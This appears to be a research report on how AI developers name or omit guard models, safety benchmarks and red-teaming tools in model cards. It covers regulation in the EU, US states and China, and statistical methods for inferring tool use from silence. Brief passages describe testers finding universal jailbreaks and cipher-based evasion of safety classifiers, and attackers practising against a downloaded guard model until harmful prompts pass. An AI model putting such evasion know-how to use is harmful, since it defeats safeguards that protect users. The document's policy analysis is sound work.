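The length of a safety section is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the tools used. Z.ai named SafetyBench and reported its results in one paragraph. The Institute of Foundation Models gave its testing framework, its judge model and the number of answers in a single sentence about its chat tests. Moonshot's two pages on Kimi K2 name four public tools. OpenAI's section is far longer and has more results than any of these, but most of the tests behind its results are internal.

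A short safety section can also be useless, and Kimi K3's card has no safety section. Olmo 3's report is long and names its tests and its judge.

The long sections on internal tests are still worth reading. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks resemble real conversations, and its experiment with retraining gpt-oss to be dangerous addressed a risk that SafetyBench can't measure. A business choosing a model would learn more from OpenAI's tests than from a multiple-choice test on which the leading models differ by less than a point. Z.ai's paragraph is more useful to someone who funds open safety tools, because it names a tool that a developer ran.

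So a reader has to judge how much a document reveals about the model's behaviour separately from how much it reveals about the tools. The surveys of model cards mostly measured disclosure about behaviour. Kimi K2's report would do well on disclosure about tools, even though each of its scores is based on a small number of prompts.

### Whose tools do developers name?

Many of the named tools come from the developer itself or a closely connected institution. The Allen Institute used WildGuard, NVIDIA used AEGIS, Meta recommended Llama Guard, and Z.ai ran a test from the university where it began. These are cases of use, but they don't show whether developers in the United States or China use tools from the other country.

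Like DeepSeek, two of the other Chinese developers used American tools for testing. Moonshot ran Promptfoo and small samples from HarmBench and CyberSecEval on a chatbot, and Alibaba ran HarmBench on a guard model. Neither developer's document shows an American guard model protecting a Chinese chatbot or an American safety dataset being used to train one.

The evidence that American developers use Chinese safety tools is weaker. NVIDIA's bibliography includes Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. NVIDIA may have compared its own guard model with Qwen3Guard, as makers of guard models often do, but the citation alone doesn't show that it did.

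NVIDIA made deeper use of a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni*, NVIDIA built its guard model Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B on Google's Gemma 3 and trained it partly on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, so a funder couldn't count this as uptake of a Chinese safety tool.

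## Why are the names left out, and do any rules require them?

Developers seldom explain why they leave safety tools out of their documents, so most accounts of their motives are guesses. The available evidence suggests they do so because many of the tools are their own and hardly anyone asks for the names. The main disclosure rules in the EU, California, New York and China don't appear to require developers to tell the public which guard model, safety dataset or red-teaming tool they used.

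### In-house tools and readers who don't ask

In-house tools often have no name that an outsider would recognise. DeepSeek filtered its hosted service with its own V3 model and wrote its own safety test, and OpenAI graded gpt-oss with models it didn't identify. If either company disclosed everything, a funder of open tools might still learn little more about how widely those tools are used.

Regulation gives companies in China another reason to build their own guard models. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a standard from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), requires classifiers to cover 31 risks. These include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination by region of origin, and breaches of business ethics. A company would have to adapt an American guard model considerably to cover them all.

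CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use overlapping methods but cover different topics, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. Foreign tests tend to emphasise severe risks from advanced models and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to use attack software such as Promptfoo than a foreign list of test questions.

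DeepSeek named no safety tool in its first R1 preprint but named several in the version that went through peer review at *Nature*. This is the best evidence that asking developers to name their tools makes a difference. Few readers other than peer reviewers can delay publication until they get an answer, and the surveys that grade model cards give no credit for naming a tool.

### Security and commercial secrecy

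A developer might worry that naming its filter would help attackers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training methods that shape a model's behaviour, such as Constitutional AI, from safeguards that catch violations, such as monitors and classifiers. Describing the safeguards could expose a specific weakness, but describing the training methods generally will not. The paper is about models that companies use internally, but much of its reasoning also applies to public products.

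People with access to a safety classifier can find ways around it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to classifiers that weren't public, and the testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to evade detection with ciphers. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards, but a criminal with the same access would have had no reason to report what they found.

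The name of an openly released guard model could be enough to help an attacker get around it. An attacker who knew that a chatbot used Llama Guard could download it and practise until a harmful prompt got through. But this risk can't explain why a developer would hide the name of a benchmark or a judge model, since neither protects the live service. DeepSeek's choices only partly fit the security argument. It withheld its filter's keyword list but published the entire review prompt and the name of the model that reads it.

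Companies may also leave out names to protect commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that details of where a company uses models in its training process could reveal its methods to competitors, and that companies may not want to publish evidence of weak safeguards. A company embarrassed by a safety score might also leave out the name of the test, because readers who saw the name would ask for the score. But a tool's name alone reveals little, and Z.ai named three American models that it used in its capability tests, apparently without fearing that rivals would benefit.

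### Reasons that are only conjecture

A developer may have used no safety tools at all. This is hard to believe of a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, because the Chinese standard requires keyword lists, test questions and classifiers. The standard covers services, so a developer that only released weights could skip all three. Most of the companies in question more likely used only in-house tools.

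Disputes over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, could make developers reluctant to name some tools. DeepSeek has already had to deny that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples. A Chinese developer that used an American model to label safety data might expect similar accusations if it named the model.

Licences could make this worse. Chae and colleagues propose a licence for open-weight models that would require anyone who trains a model on another model's outputs to begin the new model's name with the original's. If a guard model carried this licence, a developer that trained on its labels would have to include the guard model's name in its own product's name. That would give the developer a strong incentive not to disclose the guard model, although the same paper calls for developers to disclose more about upstream models. There is no direct evidence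 that licensing has kept a safety tool's name out of a model card. NVIDIA cited licensing and privacy restrictions, but only to explain why it couldn't release some of its data.

The idea that naming a rival country's tool is politically harmful is also conjecture. DeepSeek, Moonshot and NVIDIA have all named tools or models from the other country, which counts against it.

The Chinese standard does make foreign tools harder to use. Companies must balance foreign training data with domestic data and assess whether their supply of software and tools is stable. If they build a service on another company's foundation model, that model must have been filed with the regulator. It isn't clear whether a chatbot that only uses Llama Guard to check its answers counts as being built on Llama Guard. A cautious company could avoid the question by choosing a Chinese tool, or by not mentioning the American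 one.

### The Chinese companies' reply

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders responded to Western criticism by saying that companies in China manage AI risk in their own way and should not be judged by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*.

Experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute in December 2025 commended several practices that Chinese law requires, including content labels and incident reports. They thought China's rules gave its companies stronger baseline accountability than Western companies had on some measures. A Chinese company may do a lot of safety work that appears only in documents for its regulator.

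However, managing risk differently doesn't require keeping the tools secret. Companies under the same national rules also disclose different amounts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, so the rules can't fully explain what the others leave out.

Chinese companies have also promised some openness. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and 16 others signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to red-team their models and be transparent about capabilities and limitations, in language close to that of the commitments Western companies had made in Seoul that May. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of the Chinese commitments in 2025. A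 company could keep every one of these promises without naming its red-teaming software.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Must a developer name its safety tools? | Who gets the information | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | No specific field; some answers could include a name | EU and national authorities on request; companies building on the model get part of it | Only if the developer chooses |
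| EU summary of training data | Only a dataset large enough to count as a main source | The public | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No sign of such a duty | The public gets a framework; the state gets quarterly summaries | The framework only |
| New York's RAISE Act | No sign of such a duty | The state gets quarterly summaries | Not the summaries |
| China's 2024 standard | Not explicitly, but the company must supply evidence for each item | The regulator | Only a general summary |

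The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can meet its requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers have a good reason to sign the code because regulators will assume that a company that follows it complies with the law.

Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep a record of each model and can use a standard form for it. They must give part of the record to "downstream providers" (companies that build products on the model). The EU's AI Office can request more, but only what it strictly needs, and it must keep trade secrets confidential. Signatories need only consider whether to make any of the record public.

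The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has no field for guard models, safety datasets or red-teaming tools. A developer would most likely name them in the field on how it obtained its training and test data, which covers the "methods and resources used to annotate data" and the models that generated synthetic data. A full answer might show that the developer labelled its examples with Llama Guard or tested its model on HarmBench. Only the authorities can ask for that answer, and its suggested length is 300 words for all of the data.

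Even these duties don't apply to most models under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the extra rules for such models. They warned, however, that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

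Companies covered by those extra rules must report their safety measures to the AI Office. One provision, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, comes close to covering guard and judge models. It requires the report on a model to describe that model's use in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If a company used one of its systemic-risk models to filter another model's answers, it should disclose this in its report on the filtering model. A small guard model downloaded from another company would probably have no such report.

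The EU also requires a public summary of training data. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, developers might list the main data collections and describe their other sources in a narrative. A small safety dataset could go unnamed in that narrative, and the summary wouldn't cover a test set that the developer never trained on.

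California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Chae and colleagues conclude that most open-weight models fall outside the law, since only a few closed models are known or expected to exceed that computing threshold. Companies it covers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and check whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote, a company could write that it filters dangerous requests with regularly tested classifiers, without identifying the classifiers or the tests.

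New York's RAISE Act now has very similar wording on frameworks and internal use. Both states also require companies to submit confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Neither law seems designed to make companies disclose which dataset they used to train a chatbot to refuse ordinary harmful requests.

### What Chinese companies file

China's standard is far more specific about safety tools than the American laws. A company must have a list of keywords, and TC260 recommends at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly. The company also needs a bank of test questions covering all 31 risks, with a recommended minimum of 2,000 questions. It needs two more banks of at least 500 each, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history.

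The company then runs these checks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| People read training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Keywords and classifiers scan training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
| People, keywords and classifiers each check the model's answers | 1,000 questions per method | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
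| The model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The company records in a report whether it meets each provision, attaches evidence and submits the report when it files its service with the regulator. If the company prepares the report itself, at least three people in positions of responsibility must sign it. The standard doesn't explicitly require the name or maker of a classifier, but a company would struggle to document a classifier's coverage without identifying it.

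Users learn much less. The company must tell them about the service's limitations and summarize the models and algorithms it uses. Disclosing which foundation model the service runs on is recommended but not required. The company does not have to publish its keyword list, test questions or classifiers.

So a Chinese company can have an almost empty safety section and still have given its regulator a detailed report. Alibaba and Z.ai helped draft the standard. DeepSeek may also have tests it hasn't described in public. The in-house test it published in *Nature* has 560 questions in Chinese on 28 topics, well short of the recommended 2,000 questions on 31 risks.

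Official testing in China doesn't give outsiders the missing information either. CAICT has published quarterly results from its safety benchmark, but as *ChinAI #315* points out, it doesn't say which scores belong to which companies. Some of the figures above may have changed, because the Cyberspace Administration of China has updated its rules since 2024. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a series of standards the regulator released in March 2025.

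### DeepSeek's V4 card and the EU form

DeepSeek's V4 card looks like a shortened version of the EU form. In the table, "authorities" means the AI Office and national regulators.

| Subject in the EU form | Intended readers | DeepSeek's V4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Authorities and downstream providers | "N/A" |
| Distribution and licence | Authorities and downstream providers | Section included; MIT licence |
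| Intended or restricted uses | Authorities and downstream providers | Terms of service for the hosted model; the licence for the weights |
| Required hardware and software | Downstream providers | Pointer to the Hugging Face page |
| Sources of data | Authorities and downstream providers | Web text, licensed data, generated examples and some user input |
| How the developer annotated data and generated synthetic data | Authorities | "Manually or automatically" |
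| Screening for illegal content and personal data | Authorities | Personal data only |
| Training process, computing power and energy | Authorities | No separate sections |
| Safety tests | No field | No section |

The card's five parts match the parts of the form that contain something for downstream providers. The card leaves out the parts on the training process, computing power and energy, which are only for the authorities. DeepSeek therefore probably started from the form and published roughly what it would have to give to businesses in Europe. This is an inference from the layout, and a company could choose similar headings independently. But it would also explain why the card for a major model omits all its test results.

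The form's instructions also partly explain the "N/A" entries. Under "Model dependencies", a developer must list any general-purpose model that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one, and otherwise write "N/A". A guard model that cleaned the training data doesn't count, because the developer didn't turn it into the new model. The instructions explain the same entry for V3.2 less well, because DeepSeek developed that model from an earlier one.

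DeepSeek might have published the card either to meet the documentation rules or to qualify for the open-model exemption from them. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and Chae and colleagues note that a model card can often satisfy this condition. Neither the rules nor the exemption required DeepSeek to name a safety tool.

### A safety card that would name some of the tools

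Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models, with two main additions. "Heritage" covers the earlier models that shaped the new one, including any that only wrote training examples or scored answers. "Alignment provenance" covers how the developer trained the model to behave safely and whether the feedback came from people or another model. The card also has space for results on indirect requests, role-play and conversations that escalate.

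It would reveal some kinds of tools more reliably than others:

| Tool | Where it would appear on the card | Would readers learn its name? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model in safety tests | Judge model | Yes |
| Model that scored answers for training | AI feedback model and its provider | Yes |
| Jailbreak test | Jailbreak test set | Yes |
| Red-teaming software | Adversarial prompting methods | Perhaps |
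| Safety dataset written by people | Box for whether the developer documented its data sources, with a link | Only if the linked document has it |
| Guard model that cleaned training data | Box for whether the developer filtered the content | Not necessarily |
| Filter applied to the model's answers | Box for filtering after training | Not necessarily |

The card would have required OpenAI to identify the grading models for gpt-oss. It would have revealed less about NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, because NVIDIA could have ticked a box for data filtering without naming the classifier. Chae and colleagues designed the card for downloadable weights, so it wouldn't cover the filters around a hosted chatbot. Adding a line for the name, version and role of each guard model and safety dataset would fix most of these gaps.

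Chae and colleagues make the benchmark section optional because they think the source of a model's behaviour matters more than its scores. That makes sense for a business worried about inherited flaws. But most of the known cases of Chinese developers using American safety tools involve tests, so anyone tracking the use of those tools would need the benchmark section too.

### Bills of materials for AI

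A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. Software companies use these lists to quickly check whether a program contains a component with a newly discovered flaw. A machine-readable version for AI would let researchers search thousands of models for a particular tool instead of reading each model's report.

Chae and colleagues suggest that developers publish the safety card as structured data and sign it cryptographically, so that readers could detect later changes. They also suggest that websites such as Hugging Face pass the information along automatically when someone retrains a model and posts the new version. Hugging Face pages already have machine-readable fields for base models and training datasets, so a field for safety tools would be a small addition.

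An ordinary list of components wouldn't be enough, though. A benchmark or judge model isn't part of the finished product, so the list would also have to cover tools used in testing, along with their roles. Part of a list for R1 might look like this, using what DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature*:

| Component | Maker | Role | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Guard model | Deployed in the hosted service |
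| HarmBench | American universities and others | Test set | Run with a different judge |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | OpenAI | Judge model | Run on HarmBench and in-house tests |
| 12,000 questions about harmlessness | Not disclosed | Safety dataset | Used in training |

One advantage of a fixed format, as the last row shows, is that a missing name leaves a visible gap. In a long report, a reader may not notice that the developer never said where its safety questions came from.

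### Objections to fuller disclosure

Disclosure takes time and can fail to inform anyone. Critics point to privacy notices and nutrition labels, which burden companies and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues answer that those disclosures are written for ordinary consumers, while model cards are for technically capable developers. They also warn that weak voluntary disclosure may lead governments to impose stricter rules. They accept that a card shouldn't overwhelm its readers, though their template has nine sections and dozens of boxes. The objection about time is much weaker for a short list of tools, since the staff who ran the tests already know what they used.

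Developers could also report selectively. Chae and colleagues reply that this is harder when a company's card, usage policy and licence all have to agree, and that outside audits could help. Comparing the documents wouldn't reveal a missing tool name, because usage policies and licences have no reason to include one. An audit could, but only if the auditor saw the company's internal records. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that company reports in general can be hard to confirm without inside access. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can use a published statement against them if it turns out to be false. That risk does little to stop companies from omitting a tool, though it does give them a reason not to invent one.

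Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a general summary of details that could help attackers and giving a confidential version to regulators or trusted auditors. This would protect a company's filter, but researchers measuring how widely safety tools are used would learn little from a summary that mentioned only "classifiers". A regulator could help by publishing totals, such as how many companies use a given open guard model, without naming the companies.

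Safetywashing, meaning measures that make a company look safe without making its models safer, is a harder problem. If cards earned credit for naming respected tools, a company could run a few prompts from each tool and list them all. Moonshot's much reduced run of HarmBench on Kimi K2 shows that naming a tool doesn't guarantee thorough testing, even when there is no intent to mislead. Chae and colleagues want disclosure to focus on substantive safety outcomes rather than lists of metrics. For tools, that would mean reporting the version, the number of prompts, any changes and the result alongside the name.

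## What does a card's silence show?

A model card's silence about a safety tool is good evidence of non-use only when developers who use such tools normally name them. Often they don't, and DeepSeek's two accounts of R1 show how much even one developer's disclosure can vary. The right conclusion depends on *p*, the probability, as judged before reading the card, that the developer used the tool, and on the disclosure rate *d*, the probability that a developer who uses a tool says so publicly.

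### From silence to a probability

Suppose that 100 developers publish cards and 50 of them use a certain guard model. If the disclosure rate is 0.1, five users name the model in their cards and 45 don't. The 50 non-users don't name it either, so 95 cards don't mention it, and 45 of those come from users. A developer whose card doesn't mention the model therefore has a 47% chance of using it, slightly less than the 50% chance for all 100 developers. If the disclosure rate is 0.9, only five users leave it out, and the chance falls to 5 in 55, or 9%.

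The general formula is

$$P(\text{use}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

It assumes that no developer names a tool it didn't use. The table gives the probability of use after a silent card.

| Probability before reading | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

Two people can therefore read the same silent card, agree on the disclosure rate, and still disagree about whether the developer used the tool.

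Archaeologists face the same problem when they dig and find nothing. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, measures the strength of such evidence by how much more likely an empty dig is at an uninhabited site than at an inhabited one:

$$R=\frac{1-\alpha q}{1-\alpha}$$

Here *α* is the chance of finding a trace if one exists, and *q* is the chance that a stray trace from elsewhere has ended up at an uninhabited site. When *q* is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.1 if *α* is 0.1, as it might be for rare fossils, and about 5 if *α* is 0.8, as in a careful excavation. For model cards without false mentions, the ratio is 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the disclosure rate. This gives 1.1 when *d* is 0.1 and 10 when *d* is 0.9.

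Archaeologists can often infer that something was absent from a lack of remains, because people leave a lot of pottery and stone behind without meaning to. A historical text's silence is usually much weaker evidence, according to Wallach, since a writer may leave out an event for many reasons. Model cards are more like historical texts, because their authors choose what to include.

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) lists three conditions for a reasonable argument from silence, which the philosopher John Lange proposed in 1966. There must be a document that doesn't mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author couldn't have overlooked. Most model cards fail the second condition, since few developers set out to list every safety tool they used. They may also fail the third, because the person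 who writes the card may not know which small datasets another team mixed into the training data.

The reader also has to look in the right place. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of bear tracks around a cabin. The lack of tracks is evidence that no bear came, but only for someone who looked outside. If 60% of a tool's users name it somewhere but only half of those do so on Hugging Face, the disclosure rate for someone who reads only Hugging Face pages is 30%.

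Stephens also imagines a friend at the cabin who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then no evidence, because it would look the same whether or not a bear had come by. Similarly, a company with a policy of never naming its tools has a disclosure rate of zero, so its silence doesn't change the probability that it uses them.

Several silent documents are stronger evidence than one that a developer doesn't use a tool, but often not by much. If there is a 50% chance that a developer uses a tool, and a 20% chance that each document would mention it if so, one silent document lowers the chance of use to 44%. Five would lower it to 25% if the developer decided what to disclose separately for each document. But if it settled on one policy and used the same template throughout, the other four add nothing. DeepSeek's cards for V3.2 and V4 have identical data sections, so they should count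 as little more than one document on that subject.

### Fourteen image and video generators

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) documents a case of widespread silence. The researchers looked for public model or system cards for 14 widely used image and video generators from popular leaderboards. They recorded whether each card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content or child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

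Nine of the generators had a card and five, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had none. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 covered children and CSAM. OpenAI's card for DALL-E 3 covered explicit content but not children or CSAM, and the card for DeepSeek's Janus covered none of the three.

Kale and colleagues warn that missing documentation doesn't necessarily mean missing safeguards. This is clearly true of the five generators without a card. A developer can't disclose safeguards in a card it hasn't written, so the audit gives no evidence about whether these five have them.

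The seven cards that don't mention CSAM are harder to interpret, because a card may omit tests and safeguards for different reasons. In the United States it is illegal to prompt a model for this material, even to test it. Some developers test related concepts instead and others avoid such tests entirely, so a card that reports no test may be accurate. But a developer can also remove known abuse images from its training data, by matching them against a database of digital fingerprints, without mentioning this on the card. It may have a reason to leave this out, since Kale and colleagues note that disclosure could help offenders find the least protected models.

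OpenAI's cards also show that one company's disclosure can differ between products. OpenAI may have started testing for CSAM after DALL-E 3, or it may have tested both products and only started reporting the results later, but the audit doesn't show which.

### Counting the developers who name a tool

A funder usually cares less about one company than about uptake across a whole country. If *k* of *N* developers name a tool, and all of them really used it, the share of users *u* must satisfy

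$$\frac{k}{N}\le u\le 1$$

The share of developers who use a safety tool is lowest if none of those whose cards omit it use it, and highest if all of them do. In the audit, two of 14 cards covered CSAM, so anywhere from 14% to 100% of the generators had been through some kind of CSAM evaluation.

Economists call this partial identification, which means finding the range of answers consistent with the data when there isn't enough data to identify a single one. Manski, who first proposed this approach in 1989, shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that without assumptions about missing answers, the width of the range equals the share that are missing. Surveying more developers doesn't narrow the range if the same share of them stay silent. With 1,400 generators and 200 informative cards, the range would still be 14% to 100%.

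Most surveys let people say they don't use a tool, which lowers the upper limit on the share who use it, but model cards hardly ever list the tools a developer didn't use. DeepSeek came close when it disclosed that it used its own V3 model as a guard model in R1's hosted service. If *m* of the *N* developers rule out a tool in this way, the upper limit falls to 1 − *m*/*N*.

Researchers often assume that missing answers are "missing at random", meaning that people who didn't answer resemble those who did. Manski thinks this is rarely credible outside ideal experiments. It would be absurd for model cards, because every developer who names a tool as one it used is a user, so the assumption would make every silent developer a user too. Counting silence as non-use is the opposite extreme, because it assumes that every developer who uses a tool says so, a disclosure rate of 1.

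If researchers know the disclosure rate, they can estimate uptake directly. On average, a share *ud* of developers will name the tool, so

$$\hat u=\frac{k}{Nd}$$

This replaces a wide range with a single number, but that number is only as reliable as the value of *d*. Stronger assumptions generally give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

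### Two countries with equal use

Simply counting the developers that name a benchmark can badly mislead readers about how many use it. In a hypothetical example, two countries have ten developers each, and five in each country use a certain benchmark. If 60% of those users disclose it in country A and 20% do in country B, three developers name the benchmark in A and only one does in B.

| | Country A | Country B |
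|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 10 |
| Actual users | 5 | 5 |
| Disclosure rate | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Developers who name the tool | 3 | 1 |
| Uptake if silence means non-use | 30% | 10% |
| Range without assumptions | 30–100% | 10–100% |
| Uptake corrected for disclosure | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who counted names would report three times as much uptake in A, although use is equal in the two countries. The same counts could also come from a real threefold gap, since a disclosure rate of 0.6 in both countries would give corrected figures of 50% and 17%. A comparison between American and Chinese developers has the same weakness unless it includes an estimate of each country's disclosure rate.

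The example also assumes that the number of developers in B naming the benchmark exactly matches the average, which often won't happen. With five users and a disclosure rate of 0.2, there is a 33% chance that no developer in B names it, which makes the corrected estimate zero. There is a 26% chance that two or more do, which makes the estimate 100% or an impossible figure above that. Estimates for ten developers are therefore poor even when the disclosure rate is known exactly.

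A researcher might know only that the disclosure rate, *d*, in country B is between 0.1 and 0.4. One named user among ten developers then implies uptake of 25% if *d* is 0.4 and 100% if *d* is 0.1. Knowing the range of *d* raises the lower limit on uptake from 10% to 25% but leaves the upper limit at 100%. With five named users among 100 developers, the range would be 12.5% to 50%. The upper limit is four times the lower in both cases because 0.4 is four times 0.1, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. To show that uptake is low, a researcher needs evidence that the disclosure rate is at least moderately high.

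Epidemiologists had a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when confirmed cases gave a minimum number of infections but few people had been tested. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, estimated that between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had been infected by 6 April 2020. Only about 0.5% of the population had been tested, so without further assumptions the upper limit would have been close to 100%. They roughly halved it by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable because most people needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test.

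A similar assumption could help estimate the uptake of safety tools, but only if the sample includes both users and non-users. Suppose researchers privately ask five of ten developers about a benchmark, choosing those most likely to use it, and three say they do. If the other five are no more likely to be users, overall uptake is between 30% and 60%. Public mentions can't replace these answers, because only users make them.

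Manski and Molinari also used the fact that anyone infected by one date still counts as having been infected by every later date. Likewise, a developer that has used a tool once will always count as having used it. Moonshot therefore remains a past user of Promptfoo even though its card for Kimi K3 doesn't mention the software. Researchers can add up names from all years to get a minimum number of developers that have ever used a tool, and that minimum never falls, but old names can't establish who uses the tool now.

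### What could give the disclosure rate?

The most direct evidence comes from developers who publish little at first and more later. If a later document shows that a developer was already using a tool when it wrote an earlier document, a researcher can check whether the earlier document mentioned the tool. DeepSeek's R1 is such a case, though DeepSeek ran at least some of the tests in its *Nature* report after the preprint.

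One case isn't enough to estimate the disclosure rate, however. Even if every tool in the *Nature* report had been in use by January 2025, the preprint would be only one document that didn't mention them, and a developer with a disclosure rate as high as 95% would still produce such a document 5% of the time. Counting each tool separately adds little to the sample, because DeepSeek probably made one decision about how much to write on safety.

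DeepSeek also chose to submit R1 to *Nature*, and this kind of selection can bias the estimate in either direction. Companies that eventually publish a full account are probably more open than those that never do, so their disclosure rate may be too high for the rest. But a researcher who collects only striking cases of companies naming tools they had first left out would miss those that named all their tools at the start, and would get a rate that is too low. The later document may also be incomplete, as DeepSeek's was about the source of R1's safety data.

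A better estimate would cover many developers, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) comes close to providing one. In 2023, the index team searched for public information on 100 indicators. For the 2024 edition, it asked developers to submit reports, which could include information they hadn't published before. The 14 developers that took part met an average of 58 indicators and disclosed new information on 16.6. If all of that new information earned points, about 41 of the 58 indicators were met with information that was already public, a disclosure rate of roughly 0.7.

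That figure is almost certainly too high for safety tools. It leaves out everything that developers withheld both times, and the indicators cover many subjects that are easier to disclose than safety tools, such as a model's licence. Five of the 19 developers the team asked are also missing, and they may be less open than the rest. One was 01.AI, the only Chinese company on the list, so the exercise gives no disclosure rate for China.

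The average also hides large differences between developers. Wan and colleagues note that about half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from new information. AI21 Labs gained 50 points between the two editions, while OpenAI gained one. OpenAI still had much left to disclose, since the highest score in 2023 was 54 and it therefore can't have met more than 55 indicators in 2024.

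Another method is to look at facts that must be true of every developer. Every developer trained its models on some hardware, for example, so the share who describe it is a disclosure rate for that kind of fact. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers scored 17% on computing resources in the 2023 edition. This is a rough rate because the indicators require particular details, but it is far below 0.7. China's standard requires services to have classifiers, so a researcher could estimate a similar rate for safety tools by counting how many companies describe theirs in public. That rate would show how often companies disclose that they have a classifier, though, and they may be less willing to name one made by somebody else.

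Researchers can also start from an independent record and compare it with what companies disclosed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) does this for harm, comparing 1,901 AI incidents with company filings. Doing the same for safety tools would require evidence from outside the cards that companies used them, such as code or staff papers. *Whose Risks Count?* cautions that incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Evidence about tools would probably have a similar bias towards companies that publish code in English, and these may have unusually high disclosure rates.

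A disclosure rate from one year or subject may not hold for another. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and found that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. They learned from interviews that developers give some disclosures low priority unless these help sell the product or meet a legal requirement. Naming a safety tool seldom does either, so developers may give it low priority too.

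The disclosure rate may also depend on the test result. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of AI vendors' reports to public agencies, notes that voluntary disclosure tends to be selective and risk-averse, and that vendors have reason to make their products look good. Suppose developers name a benchmark 80% of the time after a good score and 20% of the time after a bad one. The disclosure rate is then 50% in a country where half the developers who run the benchmark score well, and 32% in a country where a fifth do. An American test that suits American models better could therefore appear less popular in China even if just as many Chinese developers run it and they are just as candid.

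### When a named tool wasn't used

Counts can also be too high, because developers sometimes name tools they only cited or that a third party ran. A program that searched DeepSeek's *Nature* safety report for benchmark names would have found three times as many as DeepSeek ran.

Outsiders often publish scores for AI models. Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 sources published after models came out, such as papers and leaderboards. Of these, 211 contained only third-party evaluations, 17 contained only developers' evaluations of their own models, and 20 had both. These evaluations covered social impact, including bias and harmful content, but a web search for a model's name and a safety benchmark will probably return mostly third-party results too.

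Let *f* be the probability that a non-user's document mentions the tool in a way that a careless reader would count as use. Then

$$P(\text{use}\mid\text{mention})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

With *p* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.05, a developer whose card mentions a tool has a 95% chance of using it if the disclosure rate is 0.9, but only a 67% chance if the rate is 0.1. When developers who use a tool seldom name it, false mentions make up a larger share of all mentions. So a low disclosure rate weakens the evidence from mentions as well as from silence.

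False mentions also change the estimate of uptake, which becomes

$$\hat u=\frac{k/N-f}{d-f}$$

In country B, where one developer in ten named the benchmark and *d* was 0.2, the corrected estimate was 50%. If *f* is 0.05, it falls to 33%. If *f* is 0.1, it falls to zero, because one developer in ten would be expected to name the benchmark even if none used it. *k*/*N* is also no longer a guaranteed minimum, since some of the *k* developers may not be users.

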